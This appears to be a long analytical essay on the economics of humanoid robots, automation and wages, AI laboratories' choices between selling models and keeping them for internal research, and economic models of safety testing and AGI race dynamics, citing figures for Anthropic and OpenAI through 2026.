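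High development costs can also discourage competitors. If a firm spent $2 billion developing a rival robot, the established maker could cut its price to the cost of production, and the newcomer would never recover its investment. More than 140 Chinese firms still make humanoids, perhaps because a basic humanoid costs far less to develop or because investors and governments are willing to pay.

Data may give a large maker a more durable advantage, because more robots at work produce more recordings for training its software. Korinek and Stiglitz note that similar network effects can keep an innovator dominant after its patent expires. The advantage would shrink if extra data stopped helping much, or if rivals could train their software on ordinary video.

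When a part is scarce, its supplier may get the profit instead of the robot maker. If the world could make only enough precision hands for 100,000 robots a year, robot makers would bid up the price of hands. A robot maker can avoid this by producing its own parts. ECNS reports that Unitree develops and makes more than 90% of its core components.

Control of the software could be the strongest protection, since a robot body is useless without it. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) draws on an economic theory in which whoever owns an indispensable asset can bargain for more of the income. A maker that sells the body but charges yearly for the software still owns such an asset. Agility's yearly fee for Digit exceeds the expected servicing cost by about $21,000, or $105,000 over five years, though Agility must also pay to develop the software.

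### Selling the robot or selling its work

A maker could also keep its robots and charge customers for their work. If buyers agreed with the maker about what a robot would earn, they would pay its full value, and the maker would gain nothing by keeping it. But buyers may doubt a new product. Suppose robot work sells for $5 an hour, which leaves $19,500 a year after running costs. A maker that knows its robot will last five years values it at $78,000. A buyer who expects it to last two years will pay only about $35,000, so the maker earns more by keeping it.

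Buyers may also fear that the maker will sell thousands more robots next year and push down the price of robot work. A maker that owns all its robots would bear that loss itself, so it has more reason to limit their number. Keeping the robots rather than selling them also makes it harder for competitors to take one apart and copy it.

However, a maker that operated 100,000 robots itself would tie up $3 billion and have to learn how to run warehouses or clean hotels. Renting the robots out avoids the second problem, because the customer manages the work while the maker keeps the machines. Agility already rents out Digit, and Tesla plans to lease Optimus.

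### If robots take the wages, who buys the goods?

Each firm can gain by replacing workers with robots, even if automation by all firms reduces everybody's sales. A company that replaces 1,000 employees saves all their wages, but those employees buy only a tiny part of what it sells. An individual firm therefore has little reason to hold back, despite the common objection that mass-produced robots would destroy their own market because people without wages can't buy what the robots make.

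The money customers pay for robot-made goods is still somebody's income. Less of it goes to workers and more goes to the owners of robots, land and other property, who can spend it. In a panel discussion that Hanson quotes in *Tyler On Robots*, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if he earned $10 million a year, he would hire someone just to deal with his dry cleaning. He expected rich people to employ many others to serve them, motivate them and cheer them up.

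Owners can also invest, so a steel mill that sells to builders and machine makers may have plenty of customers even if households buy less. In the self-reproducing economy that Binder describes, firms would buy much of the output in the form of new factories and robots. A single country can also export its surplus, although the world as a whole can't.

Governments can tax the owners and give money to everyone else. Cowen thought a guaranteed income would be easy to afford if output rose enough. A contributor to *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages. One argument against high taxes is that they discourage productive people from working. Full automation would remove that argument, because robots would do the work.

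The objection is still serious when these kinds of spending don't replace wages quickly. Korinek and Stiglitz see the Great Depression as an example. Better farming methods reduced the need for farm workers, and farm prices and incomes fell. Rural families then bought fewer goods from the cities, so city workers suffered too. Many people couldn't borrow the money to move or retrain. Government spending during the Second World War eventually created factory jobs and trained people for them.

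Some products also depend more than others on spending by wage earners. A maker of $20,000 household robots would lose most of its market if ordinary families lost their incomes and received no transfers. Rich households would not buy enough robots to make up for this, because each has little use for more than a few.

### Do robots replace people or make them more valuable?

The economist Robin Hanson, who modelled growth with intelligent machines in 2001, expects robots to drive wages down. In *Roberts On Robots*, he describes a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts in which he compared robots to trillions of immigrants waiting offshore who would work for a dollar an hour. If a country admitted everyone who wanted to come, he argued, wages would fall to that level. In the earlier example, an employer who could get a robot for $3 an hour would not pay a person $30 for the same work.

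Roberts answered that cheap robots would raise the pay of people whose work complements what the robots do, though he called the secondary effects complicated. He also doubted that the brain is purely physical, and therefore that machines could do everything it does. A commenter added that wages had not collapsed when machines replaced muscle around 1900 or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. That history supports Roberts, but those machines left most kinds of work to people, and Hanson was discussing machines that could do nearly all of it.

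Cowen said smart machines would always complement people, though not always the same people. Hanson thought this sounded silly until he read it in context and saw that Cowen meant rich owners would want human servants. But Cowen thought that people who couldn't hold even an undemanding job might end up in shanty towns.

Writing for Econlib in 2011, Bryan Caplan, another economist, agreed almost completely with Hanson. He accepted that wages would fall to subsistence if intelligent machines were cheap, near-perfect substitutes for people, but he argued that people would live well because they would own land, capital and robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing prosperity, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep people poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this meant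 plenty for owners of capital and subsistence for workers. Most people own little besides their labour, so Caplan's optimism depends on how widely ownership is spread.

In October 2016 Hanson and Caplan took opposite sides in a debate at the Soho Forum (2016) about whether robots would "eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". Caplan's account for Econlib (2016) is mostly about the meaning of "dominate". Hanson said that tractors already dominate farming, which Caplan considered a very weak sense of the word.

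*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will still have work because AI will not be a perfect substitute for them, and because owners will spend their gains on human services. It concedes that this work may not pay a living wage. If a $3-an-hour robot cooks twice as many meals as a person, the person can charge at most $1.50 an hour for cooking, unless customers prefer a human cook. Falling wages would also weaken demand for robots, because a firm saves little by replacing people who are almost as cheap.

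### What the formal models add

Korinek and Stiglitz assume that human and machine labour are perfect substitutes, so only their total matters:

Output = F(ordinary capital, human labour + machine labour)

In a simple example, output is the square root of the product of capital, such as buildings and tools, and total labour. Firms start with 100 units of capital and 100 of human labour. They then add 100 units of robot labour, and later double the capital.

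| | Before robots | Robots double total labour | Ordinary capital also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 141 | 200 |
| Human wages | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Income from robots | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Income from ordinary capital | 50 | 71 | 100 |

Robots cut human wages by almost 30% at first, while owners of buildings and tools gain without doing anything. Wages recover once firms have built enough of the other capital that labour needs, though Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that this could take decades. If the scarce input is land, firms can't produce more of it, so wages stay low and landowners collect the gain. A government could tax that gain to compensate workers without reducing the supply of land.

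Korinek and Suh instead divide work into many small tasks and assume that machines learn the simpler ones first. People keep their high wages as long as:

Share of tasks that machines can do < capital / (capital + labour)

In the model, a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour. The starting values give 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which is enough for machines to do up to 82% of tasks. If AI could do a larger share, there would be too few machines to do all of those tasks. People would have to work on them alongside the machines, and would earn only what a machine earns. Doubling the capital per worker would raise this limit to 90%. Wages therefore depend on whether firms build machines faster than AI learns new tasks.

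| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with some hard ones left | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

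*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, stresses that wages can fall even if machines never learn every task. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing after full automation became possible if there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs". Nobody knows how many tasks will remain hard for machines, so Roberts and Hanson could each be right in a different scenario.

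### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the ambition to build machines that imitate people has become a trap. He argues that workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power in politics as well as in their jobs. They may then depend on payments from the machines' owners, with no way to insist on being paid.

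He argues that researchers, managers and policymakers have too much incentive to imitate workers and too little to assist them. Researchers like to copy human skills because people have already shown that those skills are possible and useful. Managers can swap a machine into an existing job and easily measure the saving, whereas a new way of working may require them to reorganise the company. Policymakers tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

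Taxes can make a robot profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and payroll taxes add $3. A robot that does the same work for $29 an hour saves the firm $1, but it uses $29 of resources to replace $27 of labour. The firm also ignores harm to the worker's family and town. By contrast, firms can invest too little in training, because the staff they pay to train may leave for a competitor.

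Brynjolfsson thinks assisting workers usually creates more value in the long run than replacing them. He writes that if someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Amazon gained more by reinventing the bookshop than it would have by putting robot cashiers in existing shops. But the Greek example assumes that the machines only repeat old tasks. Robots that could do any physical job could also help to make new products, so firms need not choose between automating existing work and inventing.

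The distinction is also hard to apply to a particular machine. A bulldozer helps its driver but replaces workers who dig with shovels. Brynjolfsson accepts that most technologies do some of both, so he would change taxes and support training rather than ban specific machines. His argument applies quite directly to humanoids, since their makers advertise them as able to take over human jobs without changes to the workplace.

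### Why governments might pay

A government may buy robots that cost more than the labour they replace. A Digit robot that works at half of human speed costs $29.50 an hour, including supervision, but replaces only $15 of labour, so a buyer who runs it for 4,000 hours a year loses $58,000. A private firm would refuse, but a government could cover the loss on 10,000 robots for $580 million a year if it wanted a domestic robot industry or feared depending on a rival's factories. Chinese local governments already help finance some humanoid makers' customers.

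Armies have even less reason to compare a robot with a worker's wage. A robot that clears mines or carries supplies under fire may be worth its price because it saves a soldier's life or helps win a battle. Brynjolfsson cites a 2021 report that US Navy aircraft carriers may eventually carry more drones than crewed aircraft. Two rival governments might both prefer to spend less, but neither wants to be without such machines if the other has them.

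Rivalry also makes it harder for a government to slow automation at home. Korinek and Suh calculate that a planner could keep wages growing by holding automation back. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced. If a rival automated fully and doubled its output every year or two, it could soon build far more weapons than the country that held back.

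Military demand could lead to mass production without putting robots on general sale. An army could order 100,000 of them and forbid the maker to sell the same model to anyone else.

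## Commercial reasons to keep advanced AI in-house

An AI laboratory, meaning a company that develops frontier models, can profit from a capable system without selling it, because its own researchers can use the system to build a better one. Research and serving customers require the same chips, and laboratories often have too few for both. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages.

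### Dividing 100 units of computing

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing for the year. It can sell a unit to customers at price p, or use it for research that may lead to better systems. Each extra unit of research adds less than the one before, because researchers run the most promising experiments first. If x units of research are worth a × ln(x), where a measures how valuable research is to the laboratory, then:

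Total gain = a × ln(x) + p × (100 − x)

The last unit of research adds a/x. The laboratory does best if it moves units into research until a/x has dropped to the price a customer would pay for the same unit:

Units kept for research = a/p, up to 100

If a/p is 60, the laboratory keeps 60 of its 100 units and sells the other 40. If the price customers pay (p) doubles, it keeps only 30. If better AI models double the value of research (a), a/p rises to 120 and the laboratory keeps all 100. But customers usually pay more for better models too. If a and p both double, the laboratory still keeps 60, so better models reduce sales only when they raise the value of research by a larger proportion than the customer price.

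The result depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If value grows with the logarithm of research computing, every doubling of computing adds the same amount of value, which may be too pessimistic. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that work on the company's Gemini models would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing. If value rises in proportion to speed, it grows roughly as x to the power of 0.7. Each row of the table starts from 60 units.

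| Value of research | Units kept at first | If the customer price doubles | If research value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × ln(x) | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| b × √x | 60 | 15 | 100 |
| c × x^0.7 | 60 | 6 | 100 |

The formula also assumes that all customers pay the same price. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 units serve customers who pay five times as much as the others. When research value doubles, the laboratory still serves those customers and keeps the other 90 units for research, because the 90th unit of research adds only 1.33 times the ordinary price.

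The supply of chips can grow over several years. A laboratory that could rent any number of chips wouldn't have to choose between research and customers, because it would rent enough for its research and more for every customer who paid above the rental cost. It could also compete for chips that others now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and usually pays more per unit when it needs chips at short notice. The choice between customers and research is therefore most serious over periods of about a year.

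Even when chips are scarce, the laboratory can still sell access to its AI model. It can use 60 units of chip capacity for research and serve customers with the other 40, charging a higher price or limiting each customer's use. Cloud companies can also serve the model from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do this for models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Scarcity keeps the model entirely in-house only if research is worth more to the laboratory than sales to even the highest-paying customers, and the laboratory has no partner with spare chips.

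### Erdil and Barnett's case for ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs across the economy, and relatively little by doing research and development (R&D). They think people in the AI industry overrate research.

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed around 0.2 percentage points of that and public R&D about as much, so together they account for roughly 20% of the growth. Additional machines and buildings account for about half, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour.

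These figures may understate what R&D contributes, because its benefits spread widely and are hard to trace. But Erdil and Barnett argue that even if R&D caused all of the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, 1% more R&D would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour.

Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, which are worth much more in total. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists and judge that AI could do only six of them, including just one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone. The other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. A language model's ratings of 12 research occupations gave similar results.

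Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could improve itself very quickly by automating AI research, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when it is below 1, a shortage of either limits output. If AI research worked the same way, and researchers and chips were equally important at first, an unlimited supply of automated researchers with the same number of chips would raise output only about fivefold. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be an exception.

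Inference Magazine adds that AI systems doing research would use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a laboratory moves ten of its 60 units of research computing power to these systems, its remaining experiments have to become 20% more productive to make up for the loss. The magazine concludes that a laboratory should not run AI researchers until they have better ideas than its best people. This overlooks routine work, since an AI that only writes code for experiments can save human researchers a lot of time.

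### The replies

Critics have given several reasons why AI research could be among the first jobs that AI takes over:

- AI researchers are very well paid. An AI system that costs $100 an hour to run is worth using in place of someone who costs $500 an hour, but not in place of a clerk who costs $30.
- Research can tolerate mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many failures. A surgeon has no such freedom.
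- Few laws require a person to do AI research.
- Laboratories understand the work and have years of their own code to train on.

Medical scientists are also a poor comparison, because AI research takes place mostly on computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than 60 tasks, such as watching training runs for problems and keeping large groups of chips working. It rates how much of each task AI already does, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (everything, with little or no human help). Hardly any of these tasks resemble preparing tissue samples, as medical scientists do. But Epoch AI also stresses that researchers coordinate several projects at once without a clear test of success, which partly supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that research requires more than reasoning.

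Erdil and Barnett observed that earlier automation of research programming had not caused a dramatic acceleration. Critics reply that AI had only recently become very good at programming, and that many organisations had hardly begun to use it. They also point out that Erdil and Barnett's article leaves out chip design. If AI improved chips as well as software, a shortage of chips would limit research less.

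Another reply is that a country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons might gain more military strength than one that used AI for office work, even if the office work added more to national income. Governments might then press laboratories to put research first. But this argument gives a laboratory a commercial reason to do so only if the government pays.

### Value to society and value to the laboratory

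Erdil and Barnett's growth figures measure what research is worth to a whole economy, but a laboratory decides how to use its chips based on what it can earn. This difference can favour either use.

A company that pays for research usually gets only part of the benefit. If an AI system discovered a drug worth $100 billion to patients, the laboratory might earn a tenth of that. Erdil and Barnett make this point and conclude that companies will have less reason to use AI for research. As some of their critics respond, a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its effect on economic output, but the laboratory wouldn't receive that extra value as revenue it could spend on chips.

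A laboratory can keep much of the gain from research on its own models for a while. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the company did this through a lower price and greater efficiency, without reducing its profit margin.

Research can be worth more to the laboratory than to society. Suppose two laboratories share a market, and one spends $3 billion on a slightly better model that takes $10 billion of profit from the other. The first gains $7 billion overall, although customers may be only a little better off. Both laboratories may feel forced to spend the money, but neither gains an advantage if both succeed.

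Anthropic seems to see its own position this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the document the company had to publish before selling shares. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic was trying to attract investors, so it had reason to make the plan sound promising and necessary.

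Erdil and Barnett advise laboratories to focus on ordinary office tasks, which they expect to be more profitable than research-level reasoning. Anthropic's success supports part of that advice, since its growth has come largely from Claude Code, a programming assistant. But programming is also much of an AI laboratory's own work, so the same investment gave Anthropic both a product to sell and a tool for its research.

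### What rivals can copy

Releasing a model can help competitors in at least three ways. They can collect its answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. They can use the model in their own research. They also find out what is possible, which saves them from spending years on methods that don't work.

Epoch AI explains why the last of these is valuable. A company at the frontier must run many experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and together these cost far more than the final training run. A company further behind can learn from the leaders and skip much of that expense. For example, if experiments take up four-fifths of the leader's research computing and a follower can avoid three-quarters of them, the follower would need only 40% as much computing to reach the same point.

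Companies with few chips have the most to gain from imitation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Keeping a model in-house prevents rivals from using it or training their own models on its outputs, but rivals can still hire people who worked on it. If the laboratory publishes what the model has achieved, rivals also learn that such results are possible.

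Whether secrecy is profitable depends on how soon rivals could match a laboratory's model without copying it. Suppose rivals need six months to copy a released model and 12 months to develop an equal one independently. If the laboratory releases its model immediately, it has six months of sales without an equal competitor. If it first uses the model privately for six months, it still has six months of exclusive sales after release, so waiting only delays the revenue. But if rivals could develop an equal model in six months, the laboratory loses a month of exclusive sales for every month it waits.

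Delaying a model's release may let the laboratory speed up its own research. If private use of the model made that research 20% faster, the laboratory would gain about five extra weeks of progress in six months. It would get most of this benefit even if it also sold the model, because its staff could keep using it. Secrecy adds only the advantage of denying rivals the same help. The laboratory would lose that advantage once somebody else offered an equally good model, and an open-weight release would make the same help available to all competitors at once.

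### The need for revenue

Laboratories need a lot of money for chips. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which computing leads to better models, better models attract users, and the revenue pays for more computing. A laboratory that stopped selling would have to rely on its savings or its investors.

Anthropic's published figures show how large its computing bill is. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about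 87% of the October revenue rate.

Anthropic could survive for some time without sales. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, enough to pay $70.7 billion a year for about 22 months if it spent nothing on staff. Observer reports that the share sale and a private placement could bring in another $84.6 billion. The new shareholders couldn't force the company to release a model, since its founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But the computing contracts constrain it for longer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup their cost.

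A laboratory can keep its best model in-house and still earn revenue from older ones, but it loses business to competitors whose public models are better. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to how its models compared with rivals', because customers disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions seasonal effects, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, even a few months with weaker public models can be expensive.

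### What customers teach a laboratory

Customers also provide problems that the laboratory's researchers would not have thought of. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI system can't become good at most work without practice, and that a closed laboratory has nothing suitable for it to practise on. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work.

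Reed doubts that laboratories could replace this practice with simulations, because they would not know whether the results were realistic. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that passed an automated test. Success in business also depends on what customers want, which nobody knows until customers have a chance to buy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A model that improved only against its maker's own tests might seem far more capable than it was.

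The allocation formula can include this kind of learning. Suppose keeping x of 100 units for research is worth 60 × ln(x), customers pay 1 for each remaining unit, and the lessons from serving them are worth another 20 × ln(100 − x). The laboratory then keeps about 44 units for research, compared with 60 if it learned nothing from customers. If the value of research doubles, it keeps about 71 instead of all 100. It always serves some customers because the first few teach it so much.

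OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own products in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, writing that what it learns from their use helps it improve its systems. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this because it sells those products, but Reed's argument doesn't rely on OpenAI's claim.

Reed says that he often states his claims flippantly, and he calls his point about missing data partly a guess. The argument is weakest for AI research, where a laboratory has plenty of real problems to work on and can quickly see whether a change makes a model faster or cheaper. A laboratory could therefore use a private model to improve its software but lack the experience needed to make the model a good lawyer or shop manager. Reed suggests that laboratories might get that experience by taking over whole lines of business and selling the results, without giving anyone else access to the model.

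### How laboratories use their chips

How laboratories divide their computing is the best available evidence of what they value. The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the figures for Anthropic from spending reported in the company's filing. The rest of Anthropic's computing goes to free access to Claude.

| Laboratory and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
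|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | more than half | less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions. OpenAI may need to spend a larger share on serving users because it has around a billion of them. That share is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* puts it at 40% rather than half. Press figures for Anthropic, collected by Epoch AI, fit the trend in the table. They show $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers in 2025, or about 60% for R&D.

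Anthropic's research share grew even as customers became much more profitable. In the first half of 2025, it earned $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving them, and a year later it earned $6.84. In the allocation formula, a higher price should lead a laboratory to move chips from research to customers, but Anthropic did the reverse. It told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, so it could have sold more.

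The most natural explanation is that Anthropic believed the value of research had risen even faster than the price. Other explanations are that the extra customers might have paid less than the average, and that the company was using chips it had ordered long before it knew how much demand there would be. A high research share doesn't mean that Anthropic kept its AI in-house, because much of the computing went into training models that it then sold. Tom's Hardware found no breakdown separating this training from internal use.

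Laboratories have also been able to expand both research and service to customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If a laboratory growing this quickly starts with an even split between the two, it can double the computing power it uses to serve customers and still have more than four times as much as before for research. Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled in a year, even though it fell as a share of total spending.

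### Work inside the laboratory

Anthropic says it uses its own models very heavily. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026, up from the 80% it reported for May. At customer prices, its staff's use of Claude would have cost more each month from April onwards than its payroll, excluding payments in shares. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

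When customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic gives up the full price of each unit it uses internally. If those customers would have paid the usual prices, the comparison with payroll is a reasonable measure of what the company sacrifices, even though supplying the capacity costs it much less than the customer price. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

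Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. On Epoch AI's rating scale, "led" means that an AI mostly completes the work from a general request while a person corrects and approves it. Anthropic rated the work using its own models, so an independent check would be especially useful.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods, but the difference is so large that most of the additional code probably had little effect on the pace of research. Erdil and Barnett's argument would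 explain this, because faster programming doesn't provide more chips for experiments.

A laboratory can share or sell a model's work without releasing the model. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. This arrangement suits mathematics because other people can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. It does not suit a hospital that wants help with tomorrow's appointments, because the hospital needs access to a working system.

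### Is the gap between internal and public models growing?

No laboratory regularly publishes results for its best internal and best public models on the same tests, so the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 and OpenAI's private mathematics model show that a gap existed between internal and public models in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether it was larger than in 2025.

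Other releases suggest that customers were still getting very capable systems. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Observer, Mythos is available only to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research. The two products differ mainly in what customers may do with the model, so counting every restricted product as a more advanced system would exaggerate the gap. OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release that month.

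The gap between internal and public models could grow even if laboratories held models back for no longer than before. If models improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, a three-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay would have then. Faster internal progress could also shorten the delay, because a laboratory that is already preparing a better model has less reason to protect the previous one.

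A wider gap would still be weak evidence that secrecy is profitable. Laboratories also delayed models in 2026 because they feared what the models might do, and outsiders who see only that a model hasn't been released can't tell whether profit or fear mattered more.

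## Safety, law and liability as reasons to hold AI back

A developer may delay a model because it might cause harm, even when customers are ready to pay for it. Waiting is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. A company can fix a model's dull writing style after release, but it can't recall a model file that thousands of people have copied, or recover data that criminals have stolen with a model's help.

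### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer would earn 100 by releasing a model today. There is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden fault, in which case releasing it earns nothing and causes a loss of 3,000.

Release now = 98% × 100 − 2% × 3,000 = 38

The developer could test the model first. Testing takes time and reduces earnings to 80, but it catches nine out of ten faulty models, which the developer then doesn't release. The chance of releasing a faulty model drops to 0.2%.

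Test first = 98% × 80 − 0.2% × 3,000 = 72.4

Testing is clearly better here, but the result changes if a rival releases a similar model during the test and cuts the developer's earnings to 40, or if the developer bears only a tenth of the harm.

| Illustrative case | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm | 38 | 72.4 |
| Same, but a rival releases during the test | 38 | 33.2 |
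| Developer bears a tenth of the harm | 92 | 77.8 |
| Developer bears a tenth, and a rival releases during the test | 92 | 38.6 |

With no rival, testing is profitable for the developer only if it bears at least 36% of the harm. A company may bear less than that because it is too small to pay the damages. If it owns only 300, for example, it can't pay 3,000.

The third row also describes a harm that can be undone. If the developer could withdraw a faulty model quickly enough to limit the loss to 300, it would do better to release now and fix problems as they appear. This is a reason to treat models that run only on the developer's servers differently from open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw.

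If the developer bears all the harm and has no rival, even a test that catches only a third of faulty models is worth the delay. The second row is harder to interpret. The developer loses sales to its rival, but society loses much less because customers still get a similar model. The test may also do little for society's safety if the rival's model has the same fault.

### Launch, postpone or stop

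Economists call the right to act later a real option, and they can put a value on it. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies this method to a firm trying to develop AGI. At every moment the firm can launch what it has, postpone the launch and continue its research, or give up. If it postpones, its technology may improve and the public or the regulators may become more favourable, but it also risks a technical dead end or stricter laws.

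In their model, the profit the firm could earn changes in sudden jumps. Breakthroughs raise it and backlashes lower it, and nobody can predict when either will happen. The firm launches when:

Expected value of future profits = β / (β − 1) × research spending so far, with interest

The number β is greater than 1 and depends on the pattern of jumps. If β is 3 and the firm has spent $10 billion, it waits until expected profits are worth $15 billion. At $12 billion, a launch would already cover the firm's costs, but keeping the option open is worth more.

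The exact threshold means little because the rule treats past research spending as a cost paid at launch, although the firm has already spent that money and can't get it back by waiting. Gries and Naudé's more useful finding is that uncertainty does not always favour delay, since more frequent or larger jumps can make the launch earlier or later. If the firm expects mostly good news after launch, it may release an early version that is imperfect and perhaps unsafe.

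The model does not include harm to other people. An accident matters to the firm only if it leads to a backlash that reduces profit, a case close to the third row of the table above. Gries and Naudé suggest that governments could deter firms from launching too early by threatening their profits.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

Competition becomes more dangerous if a faulty system would harm its maker and its rivals equally. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models a race to deploy AGI between two powers, with the United States and China in mind. The first to deploy takes most of the gains if its system is safe, but both suffer if it isn't.

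Leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of a safe system, π is the probability that the system is safe, and S is the follower's share of the gains. D is the loss to each side from a disaster, and I is what the leader spends.

For example, let V be 1,000, π 90%, S 10%, D 10,000 and I 100. The leader can expect to lose 290 by deploying, but the follower can expect to lose 910, so each side would rather lead than follow. If the disaster were twice as costly, both would lose another 1,000 and the leader would still be 620 better off than the follower. Because both sides bear the same cost, a costlier disaster doesn't make either more willing to wait.

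That conclusion depends on each side believing that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 290. Tan notes an earlier finding that rivals in a patent race may all choose to delay when uncertainty is high enough. In the model, the follower faces the same disaster with the same probability whatever it does. A follower that could use the extra time to build defences would have more reason to wait.

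In the example, two changes would remove the incentive to go first. One is to give the follower more than about 44% of the gains. The other is to make the leader pay more than 6,200 for a disaster, on top of the harm it suffers itself. Few companies could pay damages on the scale of a global disaster, and no court could easily collect them from a government.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme. Participants would put part of their gains from the race into a fund, which would pay for faster safety research until the expected benefits of deployment outweighed its risks. The scheme would not require a world government, but the side that expects to win the race has the least reason to join.

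Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race. The events of 2026 are a weak test of this, because the incidents were far from disasters and companies rather than states made the decisions. The incidents led to short pauses and stricter controls, and both leading American developers released new flagship models within weeks.

### From simulated worlds to staged releases

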